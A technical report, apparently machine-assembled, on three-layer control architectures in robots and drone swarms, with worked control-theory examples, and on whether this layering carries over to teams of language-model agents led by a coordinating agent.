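# Three-layer control in drone teams as a template for teams of AI agents, and where the analogy fails

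## Background: layered control and teams of AI agents

Three-layer control divides a machine's decisions by how soon each must be made. The fast layer handles urgent decisions, such as keeping a robot clear of a wall. The slow layer makes plans, and the middle layer turns a plan into actions and adjusts them when one fails. Robotics researchers settled on this arrangement for single robots around 1990. Engineers later extended it to teams of drones, with the fast layer inside each aircraft, the middle layer covering a group and the slow layer covering the whole mission.

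Teams of AI agents are newer than drone teams. Here, an agent is a language model that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Developers now run agents together, sometimes hundreds at once, and often have one agent assign the work. As in a drone team, each agent sees only part of the situation and learns the rest from messages that may arrive late, so the drone design is a natural candidate for a template.

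### One feedback loop and its limits

Suppose a drone has to hover over a fixed point in a steady wind. The point is the drone's reference, which is the target set by a higher layer. In other cases the reference might be a path or a task. Many times a second, the flight controller measures the drone's position, compares it with the reference and tilts the drone so the rotors push it back towards the point. The measured gap between the reference and what the drone has achieved is the tracking error. This cycle of measuring, comparing and correcting is a feedback loop. It doesn't require a forecast of the wind, because the wind's effect shows up in the next measurement.

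Along one horizontal direction, write *r* for the reference, *x* for the position and *v* for the velocity. A simple controller commands the acceleration

*a* = *k*ₚ(*r* − *x*) − *k*_d *v*

where the first term pulls the drone towards the reference and the second damps its motion. Wind adds a further acceleration *w*. The drone comes to rest where the two cancel, at *x* = *r* + *w*/*k*ₚ. With *w* at 1 metre per second squared and *k*ₚ at 4 per second squared, it hovers 25 centimetres downwind of the point. A larger *k*ₚ shrinks the offset, but motors and sensors respond with some delay, and too large a value makes the drone overshoot and oscillate. Practical controllers therefore add a term that sums the error over time. The sum keeps growing while any offset remains, until it cancels the wind.

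The loop cannot choose *r*. A person or another program has to decide where the drone should be, which in a search means choosing the order in which to visit the sectors. Ten sectors can be visited in 3,628,800 orders, and a planner that compared a million a second would take 3.6 seconds to compare them all. Inside a loop that makes a hundred corrections a second, it would block about 360 corrections. In that time, an uncorrected gust of the strength above would carry the drone more than six metres. With fifteen sectors, the same planner would need fifteen days. Better algorithms exist, but their running time still varies with the problem, while the loop must have an answer by a fixed deadline.

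Changing the mission is difficult for a different reason. The decision to stop searching and follow a boat depends on what other drones have found and what the operators want, which the drone's position sensor can't detect.

### How robot software came to have three layers

Gat (1998) recounts in *On Three-Layer Architectures* that until about 1985, most researchers had a robot sense its surroundings, build a model of the world, compute a plan and then execute it, with information flowing only in that direction. The world could change while the robot was still planning. If one step of the plan turned out badly, the robot carried out the remaining steps anyway, even though they no longer fit the situation. Gat calls this "running researcher syndrome" because researchers had to chase the robot to press its emergency stop.

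In 1986 Rodney Brooks proposed Subsumption, which stacked simple behaviours in layers and used no plans. Higher layers overrode the signals of lower ones. Robots built this way moved quickly and avoided obstacles well, but the approach seemed to reach its limit with Herbert, a robot meant to fetch soda cans. Gat found no record of it ever completing the task flawlessly. In two later robots, Tooth and Rocky III, the higher layers instead supplied inputs to the lower ones and left their computations intact, much as a navigator gives a heading to a pilot. These robots ran dozens of trials without failing, but a new task required a new program.

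At least three groups, working more or less independently, solved that problem at about the same time and in nearly the same way. Each connected a reactive controller to a slow planner through a sequencer, which selects the behaviour the controller should run and supplies its parameters. One of these lines of work became 3T, whose layers are called skill, sequencing and planning. *Experiences with an Architecture for Intelligent, Reactive Agents* (Bonasso, Kortenkamp and colleagues, 1995) presented 3T, after eight years of development, as a way to coordinate planned activity with real-time behaviour. Gat's own system, ATLANTIS, has a controller, a sequencer and a deliberator. In 3T the planner produces plans for the sequencer to execute, whereas in ATLANTIS the sequencer is in control and calls the deliberator when needed.

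Gat explains the division into three layers by how each one uses internal state, the information a program stores about the world. Stored information can stop matching reality, and the risk depends on what the information is about. The controller stores almost nothing and works from current sensor readings. The sequencer stores a memory of what has happened. The deliberator stores predictions, the kind of state most likely to be wrong.

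Each pass of the controller must finish within a short, fixed time, and any information it stores between passes should expire soon. Because no designer can prevent every failure, the controller should also detect its own failures so that the layers above can respond. The sequencer may keep records but should not search through alternatives or project into the future. The deliberator has no time limit, and the robot may switch behaviours several times before it produces a result.

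Alfred, a robot that Gat entered in a 1993 contest, illustrates this division. When its sonar detected an obstacle ahead to the left, the controller turned the robot right. When the obstacle was straight ahead, the controller had no information favouring either side, so the sequencer chose the direction. In a maze, the sequencer recorded the turns Alfred made while following a wall, and the deliberator compared that record with a map until only one location fitted. Alfred was the only robot to complete the maze event, although Gat calls its planning algorithms trivial. Backing away after a collision should have been the sequencer's job, but the controller handled it because the collision strained the motors and only the controller could relieve them fast enough.

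Gat notes that the guidelines come from experience with particular environments and algorithms, not from a theoretical derivation. "Fast" and "slow" are relative to how quickly the surroundings change. If the surroundings changed slowly enough, or the planner were fast enough, the controller could contain the planner. This wasn't feasible for a robot in a corridor, but it may well be for a software agent editing files, since the files often stay unchanged while the agent works.

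### The names of the layers

Drone engineers adopted the three levels but renamed some of them. In *Distributed control and navigation system for quadrotor UAVs in GPS-denied environments*, Yakovlev, Khithov and colleagues (2016) divide drone control into a strategic level for planning, a tactical level for navigation and a reactive level for sensors and motors. In their system, the drone's built-in flight controller performed the basic manoeuvres, while a laptop on the ground, connected by wi-fi, built a shared map and chose each drone's next destination. They left out the strategic level because the drone team had only one task.

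From here on, this report calls the lowest layer the operational layer. Military doctrine uses "operational" differently, for the level between tactical and strategic.

| Layer | What it decides in a drone team | Nearest layer in 3T | Nearest layer in ATLANTIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | The goals of the whole team, and when to change them | Planning | Deliberator |
| Tactical | Who does what within a group, adjusted as the group reports back | Sequencing | Sequencer |
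| Operational | What one drone does next | Skill | Controller |

The match is loose because 3T and ATLANTIS put all three layers inside one robot, where messages travel over a cable or through a few lines of code, while a drone team spreads the layers over separate machines. The ten drones of a 2021 experiment, described in the next section, are an example. A link is the channel that carries messages between layers or between team members, and a radio link may be slow or fail. Message age is the time between the observation a message reports and when the receiver uses it. If a drone flies at 5 metres per second and its position report is 8 seconds old, the drone may be 40 metres from its reported position.

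Each layer also has a timescale, the typical time between its decisions. This may be a hundredth of a second for a position controller and several minutes for a layer that reassigns search sectors. Timescale separation means that a lower layer settles well before the layer above it decides again. A drone that takes ten seconds to reach a new position easily meets this condition if its group layer moves it every five minutes. If the group layer sent a new position every two seconds, the drone would never arrive, and the group layer would be correcting it while it was still carrying out the previous command. A later section gives the exact conditions from control theory under which separated layers can be designed one at a time.

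### Language-model agents and how they share work

A language model continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. A developer turns the model into an agent by wrapping it in a program that supplies a goal and a list of tools. The model writes a request to use a tool, and the program carries out the request and adds the result to the text. The model then writes its next request from the longer text. This repeats until the model reports that it has finished or the program stops it.

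A model's context is the text available to it at a given step. *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025), published by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, defines it as the set of tokens included when the model generates output. The context window is the largest context a model can take. In 2025 Anthropic described a research system that cut off any context beyond 200,000 tokens, which made it important to retain the plan (quoted by the programmer Simon Willison). In Gat's terms, a context is internal state, and it goes stale in the same way. If an agent read a file an hour ago and another agent has since rewritten it, the first agent's context still contains the old version.

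In a team, a lead agent divides and assigns the work, and worker agents, also called subagents or helpers, carry out the parts. Anthropic's *Building agents* (2026) describes subagents as having their own context window, tools and instructions under a coordinator. An assignment is ordinary text. According to the description Willison quotes, it must give the worker an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) reports the same pattern in Anthropic's programming tool, where a lead delegates research, debugging and building to teammates that work in parallel.

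The pattern also works with very large teams. Martin (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, describes one lead agent and 999 helpers that wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The developers told the lead to split the problem and assign the parts, and told the helpers to consult the lead if a task was unclear. The agents claimed tasks, shared notes and logged finished work in a common database. An automatic grader then tested each submitted proof. This is an external check, a test that does not depend on the agent's own report of success. Test suites play a similar role for ordinary software.

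### The analogy

A worker agent choosing its next tool call corresponds to the operational layer of a drone team, and a lead agent dividing the work corresponds to the tactical layer. The strategic layer is whoever sets the team's goals, in Martin's case the people who wrote the list of statements to prove. Task descriptions take the place of references, messages and shared databases serve as links, and a failed external check is the closest equivalent to a tracking error.

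*A Taxonomy of Hierarchical Multi-Agent Systems* (Moore, 2025) provides a single scheme that can describe both drone teams and teams of AI agents. Its five axes cover who holds control, which way information flows, whether roles are fixed, how far the layers differ in timescale, and whether the communication network can change. To illustrate the timescale axis, Moore describes a drone search in which a top layer assigns sectors for the next thirty minutes while each drone picks its path second by second. Moore places 3T and ATLANTIS on the same axis, each with a slow deliberative layer, a middle executive layer and a fast reactive layer.

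Moore's taxonomy treats language-model agents mostly as a future possibility. Moore compares six coordination methods on each axis, including auctions and consensus algorithms, but not teams of language-model agents. Because language models can produce false or ambiguous output, Moore would use them for planning or advice and leave execution to conventional controllers. This design is more cautious than the teams above, which also use language models in the operational layer. The taxonomy provides terms for comparing drone teams with teams of language models, but no evidence that a layered team of language models behaves like a layered team of drones.

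Some evidence favours hierarchy. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents cooperate efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined inputs and outputs, but have trouble when they are long-lived peers with no clear ranking. A lead that assigns bounded tasks keeps agents closer to the tool-like arrangement.

Moore's scheme, though, puts hierarchy of control and separation in time on different axes. One end of the timescale axis is for systems whose members all decide at the same rate, such as a swarm of identical robots that each act once a second. A lead agent and its workers may be close to that end, even if the chain of command is clear, if they run on the same model and take about as long over each step. Anthropic recommends subagents when a single context becomes overloaded, when several tasks can run in parallel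 with fresh contexts, or when one agent has trouble choosing among its tools or has conflicting instructions. A robot's planner and controller were originally put in separate layers because they run at different speeds, but none of Anthropic's reasons is a difference in speed.

The drone design is meant to let a team keep working when messages are late, let each aircraft handle disturbances on its own, and let engineers build the layers separately. The question is which of these properties carry over to teams of language-model agents, and under what conditions.

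## A ten-drone team with three decision layers

*Preliminary Experimental Results of Context-Aware Teams of Multiple Autonomous Agents* (Martinez-Lorenzo, Hudack and colleagues, 2021) describes a team of ten small drones that had to find a person in an open area and keep watching, even if the person drove off in a car. The US Air Force Research Laboratory funded the work. The drones formed three groups, and each drone carried software for all three decision layers.

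### What each layer perceives, decides and sends

| Layer | What it perceives | What it decides | What it sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic | Events that call for a change in the team's strategy | Whether another group should start or take over | Orders to other groups, such as a take-off command with a position |
| Tactical | Observations that matter to the group's joint task, made by the drone itself or by others in its group | When drones in the group should change what they are doing | Messages within the group, such as a command to land |
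| Operational | People, cars and other objects around one drone | Where the drone turns and flies next | Speed or position targets for the drone's own flight controller |

A drone in this design can carry a colour camera, an infrared camera and a radar. An onboard neural network reduces their raw data to a short list of the objects in view. For each object, the list gives its type, the network's confidence in that type, its distance and direction, and its GPS position. The network produces a new list five times a second (5 Hz). Martinez-Lorenzo and colleagues expect the same architecture to reach 100 to 1,000 Hz.

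The operational layer computes the next movement from this list and the drone's current state. The possible states are idle, taking off or landing, searching, following, tracking, flying to a GPS position and returning to base, and a drone can be in several at once. The layer then passes a target speed or position to the flight controller, which corrects for wind with a feedback loop like the one in the hovering example.

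Few observations need to leave the drone. A drone shares observations that affect its group's joint task with the rest of the group, and those that call for a new strategy with other groups. Some observations do both. For example, a drone that sees the person get into a car can tell its own group to return home and another group to begin.

### Message rates and loop rates

Tactical messages averaged about 0.01 Hz, or one every 100 seconds, and strategic messages about 0.005 Hz, or one every 200 seconds. These rates differ only by a factor of two, perhaps because a single event can trigger both kinds of message. Each drone's sensing software is much faster, producing about 500 lists of objects between tactical messages.

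Both message figures are average event rates, so they don't show how fast a layer makes decisions. One take-off message in a 200-second mission averages 0.005 Hz, whether the software checked for the triggering event five times a second or once a minute. The averages also can't establish that the layers operate on separate timescales, since two strategic messages could arrive a second apart and still average one every 200 seconds over a long mission.

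*Intelligent Three-Level Learning Architecture for Autonomous UAV Swarms in Search-and-Rescue Operations* (Bychkov, 2026) gives loop rates for a proposed swarm. Each drone's own controller would run every 10 to 50 milliseconds, the group layer every 0.1 to 1 second, and the strategic layer every 1 to 10 seconds. These ranges don't guarantee that the layers run at different rates, since the group and strategic layers could both run once a second. The design is theoretical so far, and simulation and flight tests are still to come.

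### Rules loaded before take-off

The operator of the ten-drone team specifies a general mission, in this case to search for people in a region and monitor them. Before the flight, an offline planning program turns the mission into a policy for each layer and loads all three policies into every drone. A policy is a rule that determines how the drone responds to what it observes.

The strategic layer is therefore a set of rules that every drone carries, and no drone acts as commander. Any drone that detects the right event can start the next stage of the mission. A ground station could still order the drones to land, but the team did not need it to choose a strategy during the flight. Messages can also be very short, because a pursuing drone already has the rules for what to do when it gets there and needs only a take-off command and a position.

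In Gat's terms, the deliberator finished its work before take-off. In flight, the strategic layer matched an event to a stored response, which is closer to the job of Gat's sequencer. This layer is slow because the events that trigger it are rare, unlike a robot's planner, which is slow because it has a lot to compute. A lead agent in a team of language models differs from both because it can write new assignments during the work.

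The drawback is that stored rules cover only what the planner anticipated. If the rules describe a person changing from a car to walking, they may be useless when the person leaves by bicycle. Bychkov's design would handle surprises by deliberating in flight. The strategic layer would test candidate strategies in a simulated copy of the swarm, typically in five steps of half a second each, then take two seconds to distribute the result. The total of 4.5 seconds is within the 10-second limit. Groups that lost contact with one another would continue with their last strategy.

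Park, Jung and Kim (2026), in *LAEI*, divide the work between small drones and a larger one, the mothership. Each small drone carries a trained policy that chooses its movements. The mothership reassigns destinations and adjusts settings such as the maximum speed and the safety margin. If its messages stop arriving, the drones keep using their last valid destinations and settings. In a simulation with five drones, the supervised team finished in 84 time steps but covered slightly less ground than drones with a trained policy and no supervisor, which took 100. Park and colleagues also ran the policy on a computer small enough for a drone to carry, but they did not test it in flight.

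### Following a person, a car and the person again

In the 2021 mission, a search group of three drones had to find the person, follow until the person got into a car, and then return to base. A car group of four drones flew to preset positions and turned on the spot to keep the car in view. The remaining three drones, the pursuit group, waited on the ground. When a drone in the car group saw the person get out, it had to send the pursuit group a take-off command and a position. The pursuit group would then fly there and follow the person on foot.

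The drones used simpler sensing in this flight than the full three-sensor design. In the search and car groups, a standard image-recognition network found the target in the camera picture. If the target drifted from the centre, the drone turned towards it, and if a depth camera showed it was too far away, the drone moved closer. The pursuit drones used another feedback loop, with a chosen following distance *R*₀ as its reference. They measured the distance *R* to the person by radar and moved to cancel the difference between *R* and *R*₀. If *R*₀ were 8 metres and the radar measured 12, the drone would fly 4 metres forward.

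The event that triggered the handover was also simple. Martinez-Lorenzo and colleagues call it a complex behaviour, but at one point define it as a person and a car both being present. That test cannot distinguish a person getting out of a car from a person getting in, and their paper is inconsistent about which of the two was the trigger. The person leaves the car in the mission plan but enters it in the results.

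### Results of the flight

Two of the three search drones found the person and followed them without losing sight or hitting an obstacle. The third never found the person, but all three returned to base when they received the command to land. In the car group, three of the four drones reached their positions and tracked the car. Only one of those three detected the event and sent the take-off message. One of the three pursuit drones received the message, flew to the position and followed the person, while the other two stayed on the ground.

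Martinez-Lorenzo and colleagues conclude that the team completed its mission even though some drones did not behave as expected. That is a fair description of the mission, since at least one drone carried out each step, but only six of the ten drones did what their group was supposed to do. The handover also relied on one drone's detection and one drone's reception. If either had failed, no drone would have followed the person after the car ride.

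With only one reported mission, we can't tell whether the design usually works or was lucky. If we treat the three pursuit drones as independent trials of the radio link, one success in three gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 1 to 91 per cent for the true reception rate. But the drones shared a sender, location and time, so the trials were probably not independent, and the real uncertainty is even greater.

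The paper gives only suspected causes for the failures: lost data packets, antenna orientation, wind, sensor calibration and poor visibility on the dark side of the car. The researchers did not vary these separately, so the flight can't show which mattered most or whether a better radio would have been enough.

*Preliminary Experimental Results of Context-Aware Teams of Multiple Autonomous Agents*, published in *Robotics* in 2022, also describes the network as providing "sparse, but timely delivery" of messages. The message rates support "sparse", but the researchers did not measure delay, so no figure supports "timely". Delay matters in this mission because the pursuit drones fly to a reported position, which the person may have left by the time the message arrives.

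### Handovers and missions with repeated trials

In the ten-drone mission, each drone treated the first person or car to enter its view as its target. When two people stood close together, the tracker could switch from one to the other. A pursuit drone could therefore receive the message, reach the right place and follow the wrong person without the sender detecting the error.

Kim, James and colleagues (2026), in *PATH*, tested a handover that addresses this problem. The drone tracking a target sends the target's position to a second drone, which calculates where the target should appear in its own camera image. The second drone runs its own detector there and sends back the outline of what it finds. The first drone converts that outline to its own view and checks that it overlaps with the target it is tracking. It gives up responsibility for the target only after this check has passed for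 350 consecutive frames (seven seconds).

Of 45 attempted handovers, 42 succeeded and three timed out. The median time from first agreement to handover was 7.2 seconds, nearly all of it spent on the required seven-second check. After a timeout, the first drone stays in charge of the target, so a failed handover does not cause the team to lose the target without noticing. Kim and colleagues also found that messages arrived in less time than the interval between video frames. However, their conditions were much easier for the radio because they used only two drones, which were already close together. They have not tested larger teams, and jamming could still block the exchange.

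*Integrated Guidance and Control of a Mother-Child UAV-UGV System for Cooperative Missions* (Sahu and Kumar, 2026) provides a more informative test of a whole mission. A ground rover supervises a 14-kilogram carrier drone, which transports a 1.8-kilogram drone to the work area and releases it. The small drone makes its flight, then returns and lands on the hovering carrier. The rover authorises take-off and controls the sequence of stages, but each aircraft stabilises itself, so wireless network problems do not directly disrupt its flight.

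The team completed 17 of 20 outdoor missions, which, by the same calculation as before, is compatible with a true success rate between about 62 and 97 per cent. The range is wide, but it excludes a system that usually fails, which the single ten-drone mission could not do. Sahu and Kumar found that the three failures occurred at different stages of the mission. The flights support separating supervision from flight control in a team of three machines, but they do not test three groups that have to pass a task between them.

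### A fixed-wing swarm with five layers

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms*, had already flown a larger team with different layers: low-level control, high-level control, coordination, communication and human interaction. Only some of these make decisions at different speeds. Communication carries messages for the others, and human interaction is the screens and commands that operators use on the ground.

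The low-level layer keeps the aircraft stable. It runs on a small processor with a real-time operating system, which guarantees short response times, and its attitude control usually runs several times as fast as the layer above. The high-level layer runs on a more powerful processor and recognises targets, plans the aircraft's own route and guides the aircraft along it. These two layers cover most of what this report calls operational. The coordination layer is tactical. It forms groups, splits a mission into tasks, assigns them and resolves conflicts. Strategic decisions largely remain with the operators, who choose the missions.

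Unlike the 2021 team, this swarm is designed so that the aircraft negotiate who does which task once a mission arrives. It also uses two radio links so that a burst of video does not delay commands. Commands and positions travel over a link with low delay and little capacity, while images and video travel over one that can carry more data but may be slower.

In field tests, 21 aircraft flew in three groups of seven, each with two leaders and five followers. All 21 were in the air 110 seconds after the launch command. Liu and colleagues repeated the formation flight with 3, 7, 10, 14 and 21 aircraft, and the average position error stayed around 10 metres, a distance an aircraft covers in about half a second at its cruising speed of 19 metres per second. The flights are good evidence that formation flying did not get worse as the team grew, but weaker evidence about shared decisions, because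 only three aircraft took part in the target-tracking test. They circled a target at equal spacing so that when a building blocked one aircraft's view, the others could still see it.

### Nested loops across cloud, edge and drone

Jia, Wu and colleagues (2026) base the framework in *Hierarchical Observe-Orient-Decide-Act Enabled UAV Swarms in Uncertain Environments* on a cycle that US Air Force colonel John Boyd proposed for fast decisions in combat. A decision-maker observes the surroundings, orients by working out what the observations mean, decides and acts, and the result becomes part of the next observation. Each drone in the fixed-wing swarm runs this cycle. Above the drones, "edge" computers run the cycle for their own regions, and the cloud runs it for the whole mission.

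The main example is the choice of radio frequencies. When a group of drones detects something unusual, such as interference, it responds at once and reports to the edge computer. The edge computer combines reports from several groups, adjusts its decisions for the region and informs both the drones and the cloud. The cloud combines the regional pictures and sends frequency decisions back down. The drones act without waiting for the upper layers, which later change the conditions under which the drones act.

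In this framework, the strategic layer is a separate computer that keeps working during the mission. It can respond to a pattern that no single drone or group can detect, whereas the rules in the 2021 team depend on some drone detecting a recognisable event. But a drone that loses contact with the cloud receives no new strategic decisions. A drone in the 2021 team keeps its strategic rules even when it is out of contact, although it may never receive word of the event that should activate them.

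The evidence for the nested loops comes only from simulation. Jia and colleagues had 15 simulated drones search for moving targets in a 100-by-100-metre area and averaged the results over 10,000 runs. The three-layer version found targets faster and more often than a version with only the drones' own loops. It also did better than a version with drones and edge computers but no cloud. They attribute this to the upper layers' wider view. That view helps only if observations reach the cloud and decisions come back in time, and they list unreliable links to the edge and cloud as an open challenge. In the ten-drone flight, one take-off message failed to reach two of its three receivers.

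## Why layers that run at different speeds can be designed separately

Engineers can design and test a drone's flight controller separately from the rule that launches a group of drones to pursue a car, even though each program affects the other in flight. The launch rule doesn't include any details about rotors, and nothing in the flight controller is about cars. This separation isn't possible in every machine, because it depends on how strongly the parts interact and how quickly each one responds.

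### Strong links inside a unit, weak links between units

The economist Herbert Simon described the right kind of interaction in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). A system is nearly decomposable if parts interact strongly within each unit but the units interact only weakly with one another. Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good but imperfect insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. At first the cubicles all have different temperatures. After several hours the cubicles within each room have nearly the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After several days the temperature is almost the same throughout the building.

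Suppose two rooms contain two cubicles each. Within a room, heat flow changes each cubicle's temperature by 1 degree per hour for every degree of difference between them. Each cubicle also exchanges heat with one cubicle in the other room, at a fiftieth of that rate. After three hours, less than 0.3 per cent of the temperature difference within a room remains, compared with 89 per cent of the difference between the rooms' averages. After five days, that too is below 1 per cent.

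Over a short period, then, each room behaves almost as if the other did not exist. Over a long period, only the other room's average temperature affects a room, so one thermometer per room is enough to predict the rest. In a drone team, a short status report serves the same purpose as the thermometer. A group layer that assigns search sectors needs each drone's position and state but not its rotor speeds, because those will have changed thousands of times before the next assignment.

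Simon uses a safe with ten dials, each with a hundred settings, to illustrate how much work independence can save. A thief who has to guess the whole combination needs, on average, about fifty billion billion tries. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the thief can solve one dial at a time, in about 500 tries altogether. Engineers tuning a layered controller likewise have to search through combinations of settings unless the best setting for each layer is independent of the others.

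Simon admits that very few conceivable systems would be nearly decomposable, but argues that such systems are common in nature and in organisations. Departments in a company resemble the rooms, because most people deal with only a few superiors, subordinates and associates. One exception he names is consumption, which has strong links to most other sectors of an economy and so doesn't fit neatly into one unit.

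In an introduction to a reprint of *The architecture of complexity*, Paul Cilliers, a philosopher of complexity, finds Simon's assumption a little optimistic. The links that cut across a hierarchy are nonlinear, which makes their effects hard to predict, and Cilliers suggests that complex systems may be decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time. The objection is a fair warning about systems that nobody designed, and the building is an easy case because its heat flows follow linear equations. But engineers can decide which parts of a machine exchange information, and the two-speed theory described below covers many nonlinear systems.

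### Splitting one problem into three

Simon starts with a system that already has units, whereas *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) derives three layers from a single problem that has none. The problem is to find a rule that turns a robot's current state into motor commands. The resulting motion must meet a goal written in formal logic, obey the robot's dynamics and stay within safety limits at every moment. This is hard to solve in one piece because the goal involves discrete choices, such as which place to visit first, while the motion is continuous.

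Matni and colleagues represent the robot's motion in three ways: as a sequence of grid cells, as a planned path and as the movement that actually happens. If all three have to agree exactly, the problem is as hard as before. Dropping that requirement leaves three smaller problems. Decision making chooses the cells, trajectory planning draws a path through them, and feedback control keeps the robot near the path. Each layer passes a reference to the layer below, which passes a tracking error back up.

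In Matni and colleagues' running example, a small wheeled robot moves in a square that extends from −1 to 1 in both directions. It has to visit a circle of radius 0.1 at the centre and then go to the upper right corner, where both coordinates are at least 0.9. For the decision-making layer, they divide the square into a 14-by-14 grid and let the robot stay put or move up, down, left or right. This layer can then find a sequence of cells that visits the centre and then the corner without modelling the robot's wheels or motors.

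The planning layer sets a waypoint in the middle of each cell and computes a smooth path past these waypoints. It uses a simplified model in which the robot can move in any direction, though the real robot has to turn first. It plans only a limited number of steps ahead and recomputes the path as the robot moves. The feedback layer then controls the wheels to steer the robot towards the path, using the same kind of controller as in the hovering example.

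Since the robot won't follow the path exactly, the planner has to leave room for error. Matni and colleagues assume that the feedback layer keeps each coordinate within 0.05 of the plan. Each coordinate of the planned path must therefore stay between −0.95 and 0.95 to keep the robot inside the square. To guarantee that the robot ends in the corner, where both coordinates are between 0.9 and 1, the path must end at exactly 0.95 in each. If the error could reach 0.06, no planned endpoint would guarantee arrival. Designing the planner doesn't require details of how the wheels work, but it does require this error bound from the layer below.

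All three layers in the example sit inside one robot, so its trajectory planning layer does not correspond to the tactical layer of a drone team, which divides work among several drones. Matni and colleagues note that engineers can apply the same split repeatedly to get layers of layers. The argument applies whenever a slower layer sets a reference and a faster layer follows it. Their theory leaves open how many layers a system should have and what the layers should exchange.

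Designing layers separately lets engineers replace one without redesigning its neighbours. Matni and colleagues describe an experiment in which the same obstacle-avoidance program sent velocity commands to a drone and a four-legged robot. The two machines move very differently, but each had a controller that could follow a velocity, and both stayed clear of the obstacles. In another case, researchers made a commercial robot arm avoid collisions while it flipped a burger, even though they had no access to the manufacturer's motor controllers.

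Layers that are designed separately may still need to share a safety rule. When a four-legged robot had to walk on stepping stones, researchers put the rule for placing its feet in both the planning layer and the feedback layer, and it missed no stones in 140 steps. It failed five times with the rule only in the feedback layer and six times with the rule only in the planning layer. These are small numbers from a single robot, but they fit the theory that the planner is needed to account for several steps ahead and the feedback controller to correct slips between plans.

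Matni and colleagues also report a test in which people steered along a winding trail in a mountain-bike simulator while a motor shook the wheel to simulate bumps. People used vision for the turns and faster reflexes for the bumps. Their steering error with both turns and bumps correlated at 0.57 with the sum of their errors from turns alone and bumps alone. Matni and colleagues take this as support for analysing the two layers separately. The support is modest, though, because a correlation of 0.57 accounts for only about a third of the variation.

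### The two-speed model

The derivation so far doesn't say how much faster the lower layer has to be. Singular perturbation theory, the mathematics of systems with a fast and a slow part, addresses this with two equations:

d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *z*)

*ε* d*z*/d*t* = *g*(*x*, *z*)

Here *x* describes the slow part, *z* describes the fast part, and *ε* is a small positive number. Dividing the second equation by *ε* shows that *z* changes at the rate *g*/*ε*, so *z* changes faster when *ε* is smaller. Each variable appears in the other's equation, so the two parts affect each other.

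Setting *ε* to zero turns the second equation into 0 = *g*(*x*, *z*), which gives the value at which *z* comes to rest for a given *x*, written *z*ₑ(*x*). Putting that value into the first equation gives the reduced system, d*x*/d*t* = *f*(*x*, *z*ₑ(*x*)), in which *x* is the only variable left. An engineer who designs the slow layer with this equation treats the fast layer as instantaneous.

Tikhonov's theorem gives conditions under which this shortcut is safe. The fast part meets the stability condition if, with *x* held fixed, *z* settles at *z*ₑ(*x*) for every value of *x* that can occur. For a small enough *ε*, the real *x* then stays close to the *x* of the reduced system, and the real *z* stays close to *z*ₑ(*x*) after a short catch-up period. The errors are at most proportional to *ε*, so making the fast part twice as fast halves the bound on them.

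The fast part must be stable, however fast it is. If *g* were *z* − *x*, the fast part would have a resting value at *z* = *x*, but any deviation from it would grow, and a smaller *ε* would make it grow faster.

In its basic form, the theorem covers only a limited time. For the approximation to hold indefinitely, the reduced system must also be exponentially stable, meaning that its deviations shrink at least as fast as a decaying exponential. Layers that exchange commands at separate moments need a discrete-time version, and *Singular Perturbation Theory for a Finite-Dimensional, Discrete-Time Chi Nonlinear System* (2019) gives one. In that version, the approximation holds indefinitely if the slow and fast parts are each exponentially stable and *ε* is below some threshold. *Geometric Controls for a Tethered Quadrotor UAV* (2015) uses Tikhonov's theorem in the same way for a drone on a tether.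 The fast part is the drone's attitude (its orientation in the air), and the slow part is the tether's motion.

A simple case shows what goes wrong above the threshold. Let *z* be a drone's position along a line and *x* the reference that an upper layer gives it. The upper layer measures the distance from the drone to a destination *D* and shifts the reference accordingly, while the drone moves towards the reference:

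d*x*/d*t* = 0.1(*D* − *z*)

*ε* d*z*/d*t* = *x* − *z*

The upper layer has a time constant of 10 seconds. A time constant is the time a gap takes to shrink to about 37 per cent of its size. The drone's own time constant is *ε*. If the drone followed its reference instantly, it would approach the destination smoothly and never pass it. The motion is nearly the same when *ε* is 1 second. When *ε* is 10 seconds, a drone that starts at rest overshoots by 16 per cent of the distance, because the upper layer keeps moving the reference forward while the drone is still catching up.

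If the drone responds through two such lags in a row, and each is longer than 20 seconds, it swings back and forth around the destination, farther each time. The drone would settle if the reference stayed still, and the upper layer would work well with a fast drone. Only the combination is unstable, so testing each layer alone would not reveal the fault.

### Staying within safety limits

An approximately correct controller may not be safe enough for a robot near an obstacle. *Singular Perturbations for Control Systems Safety* (Di Gregorio, Carnevale and Notarstefano, 2026) proves that a controller designed for the reduced system can keep the full system within its limits. The controller needs a safety margin, and *ε* has to be below a threshold calculated from the properties of both parts. In a simple example with one slow and one fast variable, the threshold is 0.101. The threshold shrinks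 to zero as the safety margin does, so a controller with no margin gets no guarantee, however fast the lower layer is.

Even below the threshold, the guarantee holds only if the fast part starts close enough to its resting value. The set of safe starting points grows as *ε* shrinks.

Di Gregorio and colleagues tested this on two simulated robot arms. The first had two joints and had to move past five obstacles. Its controller treated the motor currents as if they responded instantly to a change in voltage. The researchers varied the motors' inductance, which determines how long the currents take to respond. With the same controller, the arm stayed within its limits when inductance was low but violated them when it was high.

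The second arm had six joints, and its fast part was an algorithm that calculated a safe joint velocity, refining its answer step by step while the arm moved. The arm stayed within its limits only when the algorithm converged quickly. The fast layer can therefore be a computation instead of a motor, but the same condition on speed applies.

Matni and colleagues give a related result for a robot approaching an obstacle. Suppose the planner limits the robot's approach speed to *α* times the remaining distance, and the feedback layer reduces any velocity error at the rate *λ*. If *λ* is greater than *α*, the robot stays safe as long as it starts far enough away. In the simplest case, the starting distance must be at least the initial velocity error divided by *λ* − *α*.

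Let *α* be 1 per second and the initial velocity error 2 metres per second. If *λ* is 5 per second, the robot needs half a metre to spare. If *λ* is 1.5 per second, it needs 4 metres. If *λ* is 1 per second or less, the theorem gives no guarantee at any distance. The robot can still move safely with a slow feedback layer, but the planner has to be more cautious.

### How fast is fast enough for a drone

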